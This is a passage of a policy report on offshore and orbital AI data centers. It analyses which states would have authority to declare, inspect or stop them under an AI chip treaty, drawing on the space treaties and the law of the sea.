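The main reason to generate power on site is the cost of a cable to shore. Bryson Robertson, an energy researcher at the University of Victoria, told reporters that laying one can use up a project's budget before the technology is proven. Without a cable, however, an operator has to rely on satellites for data, so Mocean intends its units mainly for inference.

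### Free-floating nodes

Panthalassa, a company based in Portland, Oregon, builds long steel floats that have no mooring. These floats, which it calls nodes, generate power from waves and carry their own servers. A vessel tows each node out to sea on its side, and the node then turns upright. The motion of the waves pushes seawater up a pipe into a reservoir, and the water drives a turbine as it runs out. The shape of the hull turns some of the waves' energy into forward motion, so the node can steer without a propeller.

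The sea cools the servers, and data travels by satellite. Energy Magazine (2026) identifies the network as SpaceX's Starlink. There are no repair crews. A node that needs new hardware is supposed to return to port by itself, according to TBPN's *Panthalassa is building ocean-based energy platforms to power distributed AI compute* (2025), which summarizes an interview with the chief executive, Garth Sheldon-Coulson.

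The company tested prototypes at sea in 2021 and 2024. Its next one, Ocean-3, was about to leave for the Pacific in early December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a vessel 170 feet (52 m) long with GPUs on board and about 30 kW of power. That much power would run about 20 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the MIRI threshold of 16. The real number could be below the threshold if the vessel's other systems use much of the power, or well above it with newer chips.

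Ocean-4, the first commercial model, is due in 2027 with about 200 kW, or around 130 H100-equivalents. A fleet would need about 75 such nodes to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents and 750 to reach 100,000. Slow satellite links would still make the fleet better suited to inference than to training, and Panthalassa plans to demonstrate inference with Ocean-3.

Panthalassa raised $140 million from investors in May 2026 and another $250 million in December, at a valuation of nearly $2 billion, according to *Portland's Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers* (Turoczy, 2026). In November it opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, to build nodes on an assembly line, and it hopes to open others around the world. The United States could count nodes as they leave the Washington factory, but it would not have that opportunity with nodes built in a country outside the treaty.

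### Which waters the projects are in

Ports and other waters on the landward side of the coastal baseline are a state's internal waters. The state has sovereignty there, as it does in the territorial sea, and can send officials aboard or demand records from the operator. Most of the projects are in one of these two zones, or would be:

| Project | Size | Status | Waters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton barge | 10–12 MW | In use for several years | Internal |
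| Natick, second trial | 240 kW | Ended 2020 | UK territorial sea |
| Highlander, Hainan | About 800 servers | Operating | Chinese internal waters or territorial sea |
| Highlander, Shanghai | 2.3 MW | Operating | Chinese internal waters or territorial sea |
| Seatrium barge | 30 MW | Design | Internal, at a jetty |
| Mitsui O.S.K. and NYK | Not fixed | Concepts | Internal, in port |
| Atomarine barges | 75–100 MW each | Concept | Coastal |
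| DeepGreen | Not fixed | Permits to study sites | US internal waters or territorial sea |
| Mocean's Blue Core | 0.5–1 MW per unit | Planned from 2030 | Probably EEZ |
| Panthalassa's Ocean-3 | 30 kW | About to launch | EEZ or high seas |

Apart from Panthalassa's prototypes, every data center in the table that has operated was in waters under the coastal state's sovereignty. That state would be in much the same position as with a data center on land. If it were party to a treaty whose wording covered its waters, it could find out about the site and declare it.

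Practical limits have kept these projects near shore. Existing capsules sit at depths of 9 to 36 m, longer cables cost more, and tidal generators need the strong currents found close to land. Ports also make repairs easier. NYK's consortium sees its quayside design as a step toward sites farther out, but says access, data links and independent power remain major technical challenges there (MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026)).

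It is less clear where Mocean would put its data centers. The company has named regions with strong waves, such as Western Europe, Chile and Western Australia, and describes sites far offshore. Because the data centers need moorings, they would probably be in the shallower water near continents, which mostly lies within some state's EEZ. Mocean's chief executive has said that farms "sited in national waters" would give a country computing capacity of its own, so the company seems to want coastal states to be involved.

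Panthalassa is the only current developer that clearly aims for the open ocean. OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) says its nodes float hundreds of miles from shore, and Sheldon-Coulson talks about harvesting energy "in the middle of the ocean". Pulse 2.0's *Panthalassa Raises $140 Million Series B To Power AI Computing At Sea* says the company would operate in "international waters". That phrase is ambiguous because people often use it for all waters beyond the territorial sea, including the EEZ. The EEZ ends about 230 statute miles from the coast, so a node "hundreds of miles" out could be inside the EEZ, beyond it, or move between the two.

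The nodes are supposed to keep themselves within a designated operating area, so a state could list that area in its declaration instead of a fixed point. This would work less well for the fleets that Picano and Niyato envisage in *Surveying the Evolution from Offshore Data Centers to Autonomous Oceanic Computing*. These platforms would move in response to waves, weather and demand for computing, and an operator would choose their positions as routinely as it now schedules work on its servers.

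### The sea as an escape from the law

In 2000 a company called HavenCo began offering server space on Sealand, a sea fort Britain had built during the Second World War about 12 km off the coast of Suffolk. A British family had occupied the fort in the 1960s and declared it an independent country. HavenCo hoped customers would pay to keep their data out of reach of other governments and their courts.

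The fort was outside British waters when the family moved in, because Britain then claimed a territorial sea of only 3 nautical miles. In 1968 an English court declined to try members of the family for firing shots from the fort. But Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 nautical miles in 1987, so by the time HavenCo opened, Sealand had been inside British waters for 13 years. McDonough Monroy (2023) points out in *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises* that no state has ever recognized Sealand as a country. HavenCo attracted few customers and closed in 2008.

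Google's floating data center, which *Time* magazine named one of the best inventions of 2008, would also have been close to land. Google's patent, filed in 2007 and granted in 2009, describes containers of servers on a platform, with wave-powered generators and seawater cooling. Scientific American's *Is Google building a hulking floating data center in SF Bay?* places it 3 to 7 miles offshore, in water 50 to 70 m deep. That is well inside a 12-mile territorial sea. The advantages listed are cheap power, cooling and quick deployment.

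The same 2013 article describes a barge in San Francisco Bay that reporters suspected was this data center. Its owner on paper was By and Large LLC, a little-known company, and reporters linked it to Google only through a lease, a phone number and a LinkedIn profile. Google later said the barge was a space for showing people new technology. The episode suggests that if an operator used a shell company, a rule based on the operator's nationality could be hard to apply even to a vessel in plain view.

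The most explicit proposal to escape AI rules came in October 2023, when Del Complex, which presented itself as a US technology corporation, announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster. This barge would carry 10,000 H100 chips and operate in international waters as a sovereign state, outside American and European AI rules. Several news sites reported the plan as real. McDonough Monroy, a researcher in the law of the sea, also took it at face value and concluded that such a barge would either be under some state's jurisdiction or be stateless and open to enforcement by all states.

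The barge did not exist. Vice's technology site Motherboard traced the project to Sterling Crispin, an artist and programmer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Solar powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations*. Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation", and Vice concluded that it "is not a real AI company", as quoted in OODA Loop's *The First $500M, 10,0000 GPU, AI Sovereign Territory*. Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* found that the pictures of the barge were altered photographs of a floating power plant that Siemens Energy built for the Dominican Republic. "Art project" is a fair description of a fictional company created by an artist, though Data Center Dynamics says only that the project "may be a kind of satire" and Techopedia leaves the motive open.

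The design was also physically implausible. BlueSea was supposed to run on solar power, but its 10,000 H100s would need about 15 MW. Even at a good site on Earth, where panels produce about a third as much as in orbit, that would take about 11 hectares of panels, far more than would fit on a barge. HavenCo could use an old fort because storing data takes little power, but anyone who wanted to move a large AI cluster beyond the territorial sea would first have to find a way to power it.

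Panthalassa is trying to solve this problem, and its history gives some reason to ask about its motives. Peter Thiel, who led its May funding round, has backed the company since 2018 and has long supported "seasteading", or founding communities in international waters (GeoGarage, 2026). Avoiding regulation is also part of the company's appeal. The nodes reportedly need no permits because they have no anchor or cable. Another investor, Clay Dumas, contrasts them with projects that have to wait for a permitting office or a grid connection.

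As with SpaceX, however, these complaints are about rules on land use and construction. Panthalassa builds its nodes openly in the United States, with political support in Oregon and Washington, and there is no sign that it wants to hide its chips from a government. For a treaty, the technology matters more than the company's motives. If the nodes work, a later buyer that wanted to hide AI chips could put them on the high seas without a cable, a mooring or a coastal state's permission.

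## Which state answers for a satellite

A satellite's legal ties to states come mainly from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Two later agreements, the Liability Convention of 1972 and the Registration Convention of 1975, fill in its details (United Nations, 2002). Under these treaties, one state may have to supervise a satellite while another pays for damage it causes and a third has jurisdiction over it. The United States would presumably have all three roles for SpaceX's Starmind satellites. The roles can fall to different states when a company buys its launch abroad, sells a satellite in orbit or rents out the chips on board.

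### Four articles of the Outer Space Treaty

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from acquiring sovereignty over any part of outer space by claiming, using or occupying it, so a country has no authority over a data center merely because the satellite passes overhead. Registering a satellite does not give a state any territory either.

Article VI makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies. This is much stricter than the general law of state responsibility, under which a company's conduct does not usually count as the state's own. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", so a state has to approve a company's plans before launch and monitor the company afterwards.

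The treaty does not define "national activities" or "appropriate". *Space-based Data Centers*, published on the technology policy blog Disruptive Competition Project, says the usual view is that the appropriate state is the one where the operator is incorporated. It could also be the state that registers the satellite, which has legal authority over it, or the state that hosts the launch, which has the last chance to look inside. Several states might therefore have a duty to supervise, or each might leave the job to another.

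Article VII makes "launching states" liable for damage. A state is a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several. Under the Liability Convention, launching states must pay for damage their satellite causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. If it damages another satellite, they pay only if they, or people they are responsible for, were at fault. A victim's government can claim the full amount from any one of them. But "damage" means death, injury or harm to property. A hidden data center that works properly causes none of these, so the liability rules would give its launching states little reason to find out about it.

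Article VIII gives the state of registry "jurisdiction and control" over the satellite while it is in space. This is the nearest equivalent to a state's authority over a building on its territory. A satellite or its parts can belong to somebody in another country, but the Registration Convention counts component parts as part of a "space object". The registering state's authority should therefore extend to the AI chips on board, whoever owns them.

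### Why the launching state is not always in charge

Several writers on orbital data centers treat the launching state as if it had all of these roles. Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, writes in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) that Article VI places a satellite under the supervision of its "Launching State". Article VI does not use that term and refers instead to the "appropriate" state. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) likewise describes governments as responsible for the satellites that they or their companies launch, but a launch company often works for a foreign customer.

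The law firm Foley Hoag's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026) treats space objects as under the jurisdiction of the state that launched them, and suggests that a data center launched by China might therefore satisfy China's rules on keeping personal data in the country. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, that jurisdiction would depend on whether China also registered the satellite.

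The difference matters whenever the customer is foreign. Suppose Brazil's government buys a launch from Florida for a Brazilian company's satellite, and Brazil registers it. The United States is a launching state because it provided the territory, and it would share liability if the satellite caused damage on the ground. But Brazil has jurisdiction over the satellite and would normally have to supervise the company. If an AI treaty required "the launching state" to declare, the duty could fall on a government whose involvement ended shortly after liftoff.

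That situation could become common. If Starship launches mainly from American soil and carries most large orbital data centers, the United States will be a launching state for most of them, including many it does not register or supervise.

### What states have to register

Under the Registration Convention, the launching state has to enter each satellite in a national register. If there are several launching states, they decide together which of them will do this, and no other state is eligible. The state of registry then sends a short list of facts to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps a central register that anyone can consult.

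The list would be a poor substitute for a declaration of AI chips. The MIRI draft, the proposed AI agreement described earlier, shows how much more its authors would ask for:

| | Registration Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Date and place of launch; basic orbit | Location of each cluster |
| Contents | "General function" | Type, quantity and serial numbers of AI chips |
| Connections | Nothing | How the chips connect to one another |
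| First report | "As soon as practicable" | Within 120 days of entry into force |
| Updates | When the object is no longer in orbit | At least every 90 days |

The orbit entry gives the time for one circuit, the tilt of the orbit relative to the equator, and the orbit's highest and lowest points. These numbers help identify a satellite, but a state does not have to update them if the satellite later moves.

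"General function" is the only entry that concerns what a satellite does. The convention does not define the phrase or give anyone the power to challenge an entry. A state could write "data processing" both for a satellite with one H100 and for one with the equivalent of 200. It might even write "communications" for a Starmind satellite, since each would exchange data with others by laser. That entry would be incomplete but hard to call a breach.

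States may add further information about a satellite to the UN register. Parties to an AI agreement could use this option to publish their chip counts without amending the convention, but they might prefer a separate, confidential list because the register is public.

Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty is broader. States agree to inform the Secretary-General, the public and scientists of the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of their space activities. Computing is arguably part of an activity's nature. But states have to do this only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and a government could easily decide that disclosing a company's hardware was not practicable.

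### A satellite with ties to four states

Suppose a company in state A owns and operates a 100 kW satellite with about 67 H100-equivalents on board. A rocket company launches it from state B. State C registers it, and a firm in state D leases the chips to train a model.

Under the convention, C can register the satellite only if C is a launching state. So suppose that C's space agency paid for the launch in return for some use of the satellite, which makes C a launching state because it procured the launch. Suppose also that B and C agreed that C would register the satellite, and that all four states are parties to the space treaties.

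| Provision | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Article II | Who has sovereignty over the orbit? | Nobody |
| Article VI | Who is responsible and has to supervise? | Probably A for operating the satellite; B for the launch; possibly C and D |
| Article VII | Who pays for damage? | B and C |
| Article VIII | Who has jurisdiction and control? | C |
| Article VIII | Who owns the satellite? | The company in A |
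| Registration Convention | Who reports to the UN? | C |

A has the strongest duty to supervise because its company runs the satellite. But it does not have to pay for damage under Article VII unless it helped launch the satellite or procure the launch. Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Liability Convention defines "procures". If A's company had bought the launch, some lawyers might say that A had procured it through the company, while others might say that only a government can procure a launch.

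D's position is the least certain. Its firm only sends the satellite instructions from an office on the ground. The treaty was written before anyone could rent a computer in orbit, and its text does not settle whether this is a national activity in outer space, which D would have to authorize and supervise, or only the purchase of a computing service. In the second case, D would have no duty under Article VI, even though its firm decides what the chips do.

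If the satellite breaks up and a piece destroys a house in state E, E can claim full compensation from B or C, which can then divide the cost between them. If the satellite instead hits one of E's satellites, E has to prove fault. Foley Hoag illustrates how hard this could be with a near miss between a European satellite and a Starlink satellite. The operators had no agreed rule on which of them should move, and a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept its staff from learning that the risk had risen. If the training run in D produces a dangerous model, the Liability Convention does not apply unless the satellite itself causes damage.

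The states also differ in their access to the information a declaration would need. The company in A knows how many chips the satellite carries, and the firm in D knows what the chips are computing. B could have inspected the satellite before launch. C has the clearest legal authority, but it may know little beyond what its space agency was told. It could order the company to report, but the company's staff and records are in A, so C would probably need A's help if the company refused.

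The problem grows when satellites registered by different states work together. Fifteen such satellites would have about 1,000 H100-equivalents, and if three states each registered five of them, each state would have jurisdiction over only a third of the cluster. *Ground Control to Major Reform* (Perry and Goel, 2026) reports that the FCC is already asking for comments on laser or radio links between US-licensed and foreign-licensed satellites. The FCC is also asking about hosted payloads (one party's equipment on another party's satellite) where one of the parties has a foreign license.

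### Satellites that no state registers

If no state registers an orbital data center, no state has jurisdiction over it under Article VIII. The Registration Convention is supposed to prevent this, but it binds only its parties. It also sets no fixed deadline for reporting to the UN, so a satellite may be missing from the UN register only because its state has not reported it yet.

The national register and the UN register can also differ. Jurisdiction follows from the national entry, and each state decides what its register contains. A state could therefore have jurisdiction over a satellite that other governments cannot yet find on the UN list. The UN list has never recorded what satellites carry. According to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, the list dates from a 1961 General Assembly resolution, 15 years before the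 convention came into force.

A company could not escape all state authority by leaving a satellite unregistered. The launching states would remain liable for damage, and the operator's state would remain responsible under Article VI and could regulate the operator as its own national. But no state would have clear authority over the hardware, which is the authority an AI treaty would most naturally rely on.

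Under the convention, a state trying to identify an unknown object can get help from states with tracking equipment. It has to show that the object caused damage or may be "hazardous or deleterious". Those words appear to refer to physical hazards, though someone who believes that advanced AI is dangerous could try to apply them to a data center.

### Sales and leases in orbit

A satellite's launching states never change, because they depend on what happened at launch. This causes trouble when a company sells a satellite already in orbit. Suppose an American company launches 150 satellites from Florida, the United States registers them, and three years later the company sells them to a buyer in a country that had no part in the launch.

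The buyer's state probably has to supervise the satellites under Article VI, because its company operates them. But it cannot become the state of registry under the convention, because it is not a launching state. The United States keeps jurisdiction over satellites that a foreign company owns and controls, and it would still have to pay compensation if one of them fell and injured someone. If the United States removed the satellites from its register, only another launching state could register them.

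The two governments could agree on how to divide the work, but the convention provides only for agreements between launching states. It also does not require anyone to tell the UN about a sale, so the satellites, which carry about 10,000 H100-equivalents, could pass to an owner in a country outside the AI treaty without any change to the entry.

A lease would be simpler and could have much the same effect. A customer can rent a satellite's chips without owning the satellite, and doing so changes neither the launching state nor the state of registry. Buying shares in an operator does not make the investor's country a launching state or a state of registry either. LaRivee and Petit report that government-linked funds from the Gulf bought an estimated $15–17 billion of shares when SpaceX went public, and ask who would own the data on its satellites, but the answer would not change which states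 launched or registered them.

Governments can learn of some of these changes through their own licensing. Under the FCC's new rules, foreign ownership is one of seven reasons to look more closely at an application, according to Perry and Goel. The United States can then ask who owns a satellite, though not necessarily who rents its chips.

### Looking for a lenient registry

Ship owners often register their ships in countries with low taxes and light rules. The Disruptive Competition Project warns that satellite operators may do the same and urges Congress to prevent it. It doesn't name any company that has done so for a data center.

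Satellite owners have less choice than ship owners about where to register. Only a launching state can register a satellite, and launching states have unlimited liability for damage on the ground. A small country that became a launching state to offer cheap registration would be taking a financial risk out of proportion to the fee, although it could require the operator to buy insurance or promise repayment.

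A company could get around this by setting up a subsidiary in a lenient country and having it buy the launch. If that country accepted that it had procured the launch, it could register the satellite. The parent company's home state might still have to supervise under Article VI, but it could argue that the activity belonged to the subsidiary's state. A government with its own launch site could offer registration more easily, because it would already be liable for the launches.

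Market access rules may discourage such schemes. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, describes a proposed EU law under which certain providers could supply data from space in the EU only if the satellites were on the EU's own register. An operator that wanted European customers would then have a reason to avoid an obscure registry. The law is still under negotiation, and it would not affect a developer that used its satellites only to train its own models.

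One proposal would make the choice of registry matter more. In *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the space company Aetherflux, suggests treating a satellite licensed in the United States as American soil for data privacy and export control. Other countries' data rules would apply only where data enters or leaves a ground station. To qualify, an operator would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

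Yaffe wants banks and hospitals not to have to ask whether their data has been exported each time a satellite crosses a border. The idea would also make clear that the registering state's authority covers the computing on board as well as the satellite itself. But Article VIII does not make a satellite part of that state's territory, and if only the registering state's rules applied in orbit, operators would have a stronger reason to register in a state with undemanding rules.

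### Rockets launched from the high seas

From 1999 to 2014, the company Sea Launch sent satellites into orbit from a converted oil platform in the equatorial Pacific. Its founders were American, Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian companies. A launch from the high seas does not use any state's territory, so one of the usual ways to identify a launching state does not apply.

The treaties also refer to a state's "facility" but do not define the word. Read narrowly, it covers only government facilities and excludes private platforms, but a broader reading could include a platform that flies a state's flag or belongs to one of its companies. If no state's facility was used, only a state that launched the satellite or procured the launch counts as a launching state. If the rocket company and its customer were both private, a narrow reading of all these terms could leave the satellite with no launching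 state.

In that case no state would be required, or even able, to register the satellite under the convention. No state would have jurisdiction over it under Article VIII or be liable for damage under Article VII. This is the closest the space treaties come to a true gap, but it depends on an unusual set of facts and on reading several terms narrowly at once. States with claims for damage would surely resist those readings.

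Article VI would apply wherever the rocket took off. The states whose companies launched and operated the satellite would have to authorize and supervise those companies. Launching a data center from the sea would therefore not free its operator from supervision, but governments could still argue over which of them had to register the satellite.

### Who supervises a computing satellite in the United States

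Congress has never given one agency the whole of the country's duty under Article VI. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) describes how the work is divided:

| Agency | What it regulates |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation, through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Launch and reentry |
| FCC | Radio frequencies |
| Department of Commerce | Satellites that observe the Earth |

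A computing satellite needs a licensed launch, and the FAA can review the payload before it flies. It needs the Department of Commerce's permission only if it also observes the Earth. Once it is in orbit, the FCC supervises it through the conditions of its radio license. No agency has the job of supervising the computing. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, the United States has no specific rules for AI data centers in space. Rules for an activity on the ground are generally assumed to apply to the same activity in orbit, though many would be impractical to enforce there.

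The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) for Earendil-1, a satellite designed to reflect sunlight onto the ground at night, shows how this works for another new use of space. More than 1,800 people wrote to the FCC about the plan, and astronomers asked it to refuse. The FCC approved the satellite in July 2026 with 16 numbered conditions and findings on frequencies, interference, the orbit, a financial bond, a launch deadline and the length of the license. None directly limits where the satellite may shine its light. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* reports that the American Astronomical Society complained, in the case of Starmind, that no other licensing agency could take astronomers' concerns into account.

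A general clause in Earendil-1's license requires the company to operate in line with the technical specifications and commitments in its application. If an operator stated in its application how many AI chips each satellite would carry, the FCC might be able to hold it to that number. But nothing suggests that the FCC asks operators for this number.

Radio licensing may also cover less of an orbital data center's activity than of an ordinary communications satellite's. Starmind will rely mainly on lasers, and SpaceX asked the FCC for only two radio bands, with no protection from interference by other users. An operator that used only lasers might not need a radio license. It would still need permission to launch, but after that it might have no regular reason to report to any agency.

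In July 2026 the FCC adopted a new set of rules for satellites, called Part 100. Perry and Goel, lawyers who advise satellite companies, describe several changes that would affect a computing satellite:

- The FCC will presume that an application is in the public interest if it complies with the rules.
- Most licenses will last 20 years, about four times the life of a satellite in low orbit. An operator could replace its chips several times under one license.
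- All licensees will have to share data on where their satellites are and where they are going. This would help other governments to check the location in a declaration.
- New license categories cover craft such as servicing vehicles and lunar missions, but there is none for computing.

The FCC may not be able to add a duty to report AI chips. When it adopted Part 100, it acknowledged that its public interest review has limits and cited court decisions that restrict the conditions it can attach to a license. The Disruptive Competition Project points out that a recent Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, makes it harder for agencies to write rules without clear instructions from Congress. If the United States joined an AI treaty, Congress would probably have to specify by law who must report chips in orbit and to which agency.

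### The search for a mission authorization law

"Mission authorization" is the American term for approving what a company will do in space, which is separate from approving its launch or its radio signals. Congress and four administrations, from Obama's to Trump's second, have failed to agree on how to do it. In 2015 Congress told the Obama administration to produce a plan, and the administration chose the Department of Transportation for the job. Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce, and a bill to give it the job nearly passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent Congress its own proposal in 2023, just as a House committee was about to take up a different bill, and both stalled.

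In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to develop a process, which became the Space Commerce Certification, run by the department's Office of Space Commerce. A company submits one application, which the office circulates to the FAA, the FCC, NASA and the Departments of War and State. If they all agree, the office issues a certificate. Perry and Goel say the office would presume approval and normally decide within 120 days.

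The Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (2026) states that participation in the pilot phase is voluntary and that a certificate "will have no direct legal effect" on its own. For now, companies still need their FAA and FCC licenses. The office chose the first four participants in November 2026 and published a draft application form for public comment, according to its *Space Commerce Certification*. Commenters could still suggest adding a question about AI chips, although the office wants to burden applicants as little as possible.

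It is also unclear whether orbital data centers need this process, which is meant for activities that existing rules do not clearly cover, such as satellite servicing and manufacturing on the Moon. The Disruptive Competition Project counts AI data centers among these activities. But the FCC approved Starmind in the same month that the pilot chose its participants, so a company can evidently get its main license without a certificate.

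The process may not last in its present form. TechFreedom's *For innovative space activities, mission authorization is the right model* supports the idea but argues that Congress has not given the office authority to carry it out. Mondaq's *Cleared for Launch* (2026) says the department appears to have bypassed the procedure federal agencies must follow when making rules. At a House hearing in July, the chairman of the science committee would not say whether the proposal was enough or Congress needed to pass a law.

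The United States can still make a reasonable case that it complies with Article VI. It authorizes computing satellites through launch and radio licenses, and supervises them through reports on their orbits and debris. The treaty does not specify how detailed supervision has to be, so a government can comply without learning how many AI chips its companies have in orbit.

### Is there a legal vacuum?

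Sharma claims in JURIST that data centers in space enter a "legal vacuum" and could become "Legal Ghost Ships", beyond the reach of any audit or subpoena. Lupi and de Sá e Frade, who advise space companies in Lisbon, deny any regulatory vacuum. They start with the state of registry, then add other law, including national licensing and EU rules on data protection, cybersecurity and AI.

Lupi and de Sá e Frade are right that law applies in orbit. Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow international law in space, and Article VIII gives the state that registers a satellite jurisdiction over it. Sharma accepts that the United States keeps "jurisdiction and control" over SpaceX's satellites, which is hard to reconcile with a legal vacuum.

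The claim about subpoenas is also too strong. An operator has offices, employees and ground stations on Earth, so a court can still give it orders. The law firm Foley Hoag points out that a 2018 US law lets investigators demand data from certain US providers wherever the data is stored. Congress passed the law after a dispute over Microsoft emails held in Ireland. It does not mention space, but the firm thinks orbit would probably count as "outside of the United States". The law covers customers' data and would not let the government demand a list of chips, but it shows that a state can regulate a company without being able to reach its machines.

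Sharma has a better case on enforcement. A regulator cannot board a satellite, and the United States has no duty under the space treaties to enforce India's or Europe's privacy laws against SpaceX. Lupi and de Sá e Frade concede that the Liability Convention does not cover purely economic losses, such as those from lost data or an interrupted service, and that it is uncertain how EU data protection law treats processing in orbit. LaRivee and Petit make a narrower version of the vacuum argument, that no legal framework settles who owns data in space or where it may go.

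Most of this dispute is about data, but a treaty declaration would concern hardware. The law on hardware is clearer, because a chip is part of a satellite and a satellite normally has a state of registry. However, no rule requires any state to record the chips. Several states may have the authority to ask an operator about them, but the space treaties do not require any of them to ask. Whether an AI treaty would add that duty depends on its wording.

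If the state of registry chose not to ask, other governments would have few remedies. They could protest, or pressure the operator's business in their own countries, but the space treaties give them no right to board the satellite or switch it off. They would have much the same problem with a data center hidden on that state's own soil.

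## Which state answers for a ship, a platform or a seabed capsule

While a satellite normally keeps the same state of registry wherever it flies, a data center at sea can come under another state's authority by moving a few miles or changing its flag, and perhaps just by anchoring. The main rules are in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS; United Nations, 1982). It divides the sea into zones by distance from the coast and treats ships differently from installations, so the state with authority over a floating data center depends on where it is and what kind of object it is.

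The United States has never joined UNCLOS. Hutchins (2021), in *Crafting an International Legal Framework for Renewable Energy on the High Seas*, counts 168 parties and considers most of its provisions customary law, which binds even states that have not joined. The US government also treats much of UNCLOS as customary law, and President Reagan claimed an American EEZ in 1983. The United States is a party to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which contains earlier versions of several UNCLOS rules on ships. But other states cannot take it to the tribunals that interpret UNCLOS unless it consents.

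### Who may authorize, inspect and stop a data center

Under Article 2, a coastal state's sovereignty over its territorial sea extends to the seabed. The state can require a license for a data center there or in its ports, send inspectors aboard and shut the servers down. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, but they must keep moving except for stops that are part of ordinary navigation or due to an emergency. The right does not cover a ship that anchors there to run its servers.

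A foreign ship that trains a model while passing through a coastal state's territorial sea is a harder case. UNCLOS's list of activities that make passage harmful to the coastal state ends with "any other activity not having a direct bearing on passage". Training a model has no such bearing, so the coastal state could argue that it may stop the ship. The ship's owner might answer that many ships process data on board without objection. The coastal state can also apply its own equipment rules to passing ships only if those rules put generally accepted international rules into effect, so it probably could not ban AI chips from those ships by itself.

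A coastal state can enforce its customs laws beyond its territorial sea, up to 24 nautical miles from the baseline, against a ship that broke them in its territory. It could use this power to catch a ship that had just left port with smuggled chips.

In the rest of the EEZ, Article 56 gives the coastal state rights over natural resources and over energy from the water, currents and winds. It also gives the state jurisdiction over installations and protection of the marine environment. Other states remain free to sail and lay cables there. The coastal state can therefore inspect many installations in its EEZ but usually has no right to board foreign ships. In 2013, Russian officers boarded the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, after a protest at an oil platform in Russia's EEZ. Arbitrators later ruled that Russia had no right to board the ship without Dutch consent, even though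 the platform was under Russian jurisdiction.

Articles 87 and 89 open the high seas to all states and bar any state from claiming sovereignty there. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, and other states may board it only in a few cases.

| Location and type | Who may authorize it | Who may inspect it | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port or territorial sea, staying there | Coastal state | Coastal state | Coastal state |
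| Territorial sea, foreign ship passing | Flag state | Mainly flag state | Flag state; coastal state if passage is not innocent |
| EEZ, commercial installation | Coastal state | Coastal state | Coastal state |
| EEZ, foreign ship | Flag state | Flag state; coastal state to protect its listed rights | Flag state; coastal state to protect its listed rights |
| High seas, ship | Flag state | Flag state; any state's warship if it has good reason to suspect the ship is stateless | Mainly flag state |
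| High seas, installation | Any state may build one | Unsettled | Unsettled |

These rules do not apply in the same way to warships and some other government ships, which have immunity.

A coastal state's continental shelf extends at least 200 nautical miles from the baseline, unless a neighbor's shelf is in the way, and in some places 350 or more. Article 80 applies the EEZ's rules on installations to the whole shelf, so a capsule resting on it 250 miles out could still be under the coastal state's jurisdiction, although a ship above the capsule would be on the high seas. The International Seabed Authority manages mining on the seabed beyond the shelf, but its powers over minerals would not extend to servers.

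### When a barge stops being a ship

UNCLOS does not define "ship" or "installation". Negotiators tried several times to define "installations" and failed, according to Oude Elferink's *Artificial Islands, Installations and Structures* (2013). He suggests that whether a movable craft counts as a ship or an installation may depend on whether it has its own propulsion, how it operates and what activity the rule is meant to regulate. The same object can therefore be a ship under one treaty and not under another. For example, UNCLOS distinguishes vessels from platforms, while the main treaty on oil pollution from ships counts platforms as vessels.

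Whether a structure is a ship or an installation affects which state has jurisdiction over it. Article 92 puts a ship on the high seas under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of its flag state, a rule that also applies in the EEZ where it is compatible with the coastal state's rights. Article 60 gives the coastal state "exclusive jurisdiction" over the installations it covers in the EEZ. Suppose a barge registered in Liberia runs AI servers in Chile's EEZ. Liberia has the main authority over the barge if it is a ship, and Chile does if it is an installation. If both states joined an AI treaty but each classified the barge so that the other was responsible for it, neither would declare it.

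Oil rigs are the closest precedent. Hutchins reports that the International Maritime Organization and insurers require floating rigs to register as vessels while they travel, but the rigs count as installations once they stop at a site. He proposes the same approach for floating energy devices, which would become installations when permanently anchored or connected to a power grid.

The International Court of Justice could have decided whether rigs are ships in a case that Finland brought against Denmark. Denmark planned a bridge over the Great Belt strait that would have blocked tall rigs built in Finnish shipyards, and argued that the rigs were not ships with a right of passage. The two countries settled in 1992, before the court ruled.

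An artificial island is a third possibility. The coastal state has exclusive rights over every artificial island in its EEZ, whatever its purpose. McDonough Monroy considers this label for BlueSea, the fictional AI barge, before suggesting that propulsion might make it a ship. But Oude Elferink describes an artificial island as material piled on the seabed until it forms land above the water, which would exclude a floating barge.

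### Four kinds of facility

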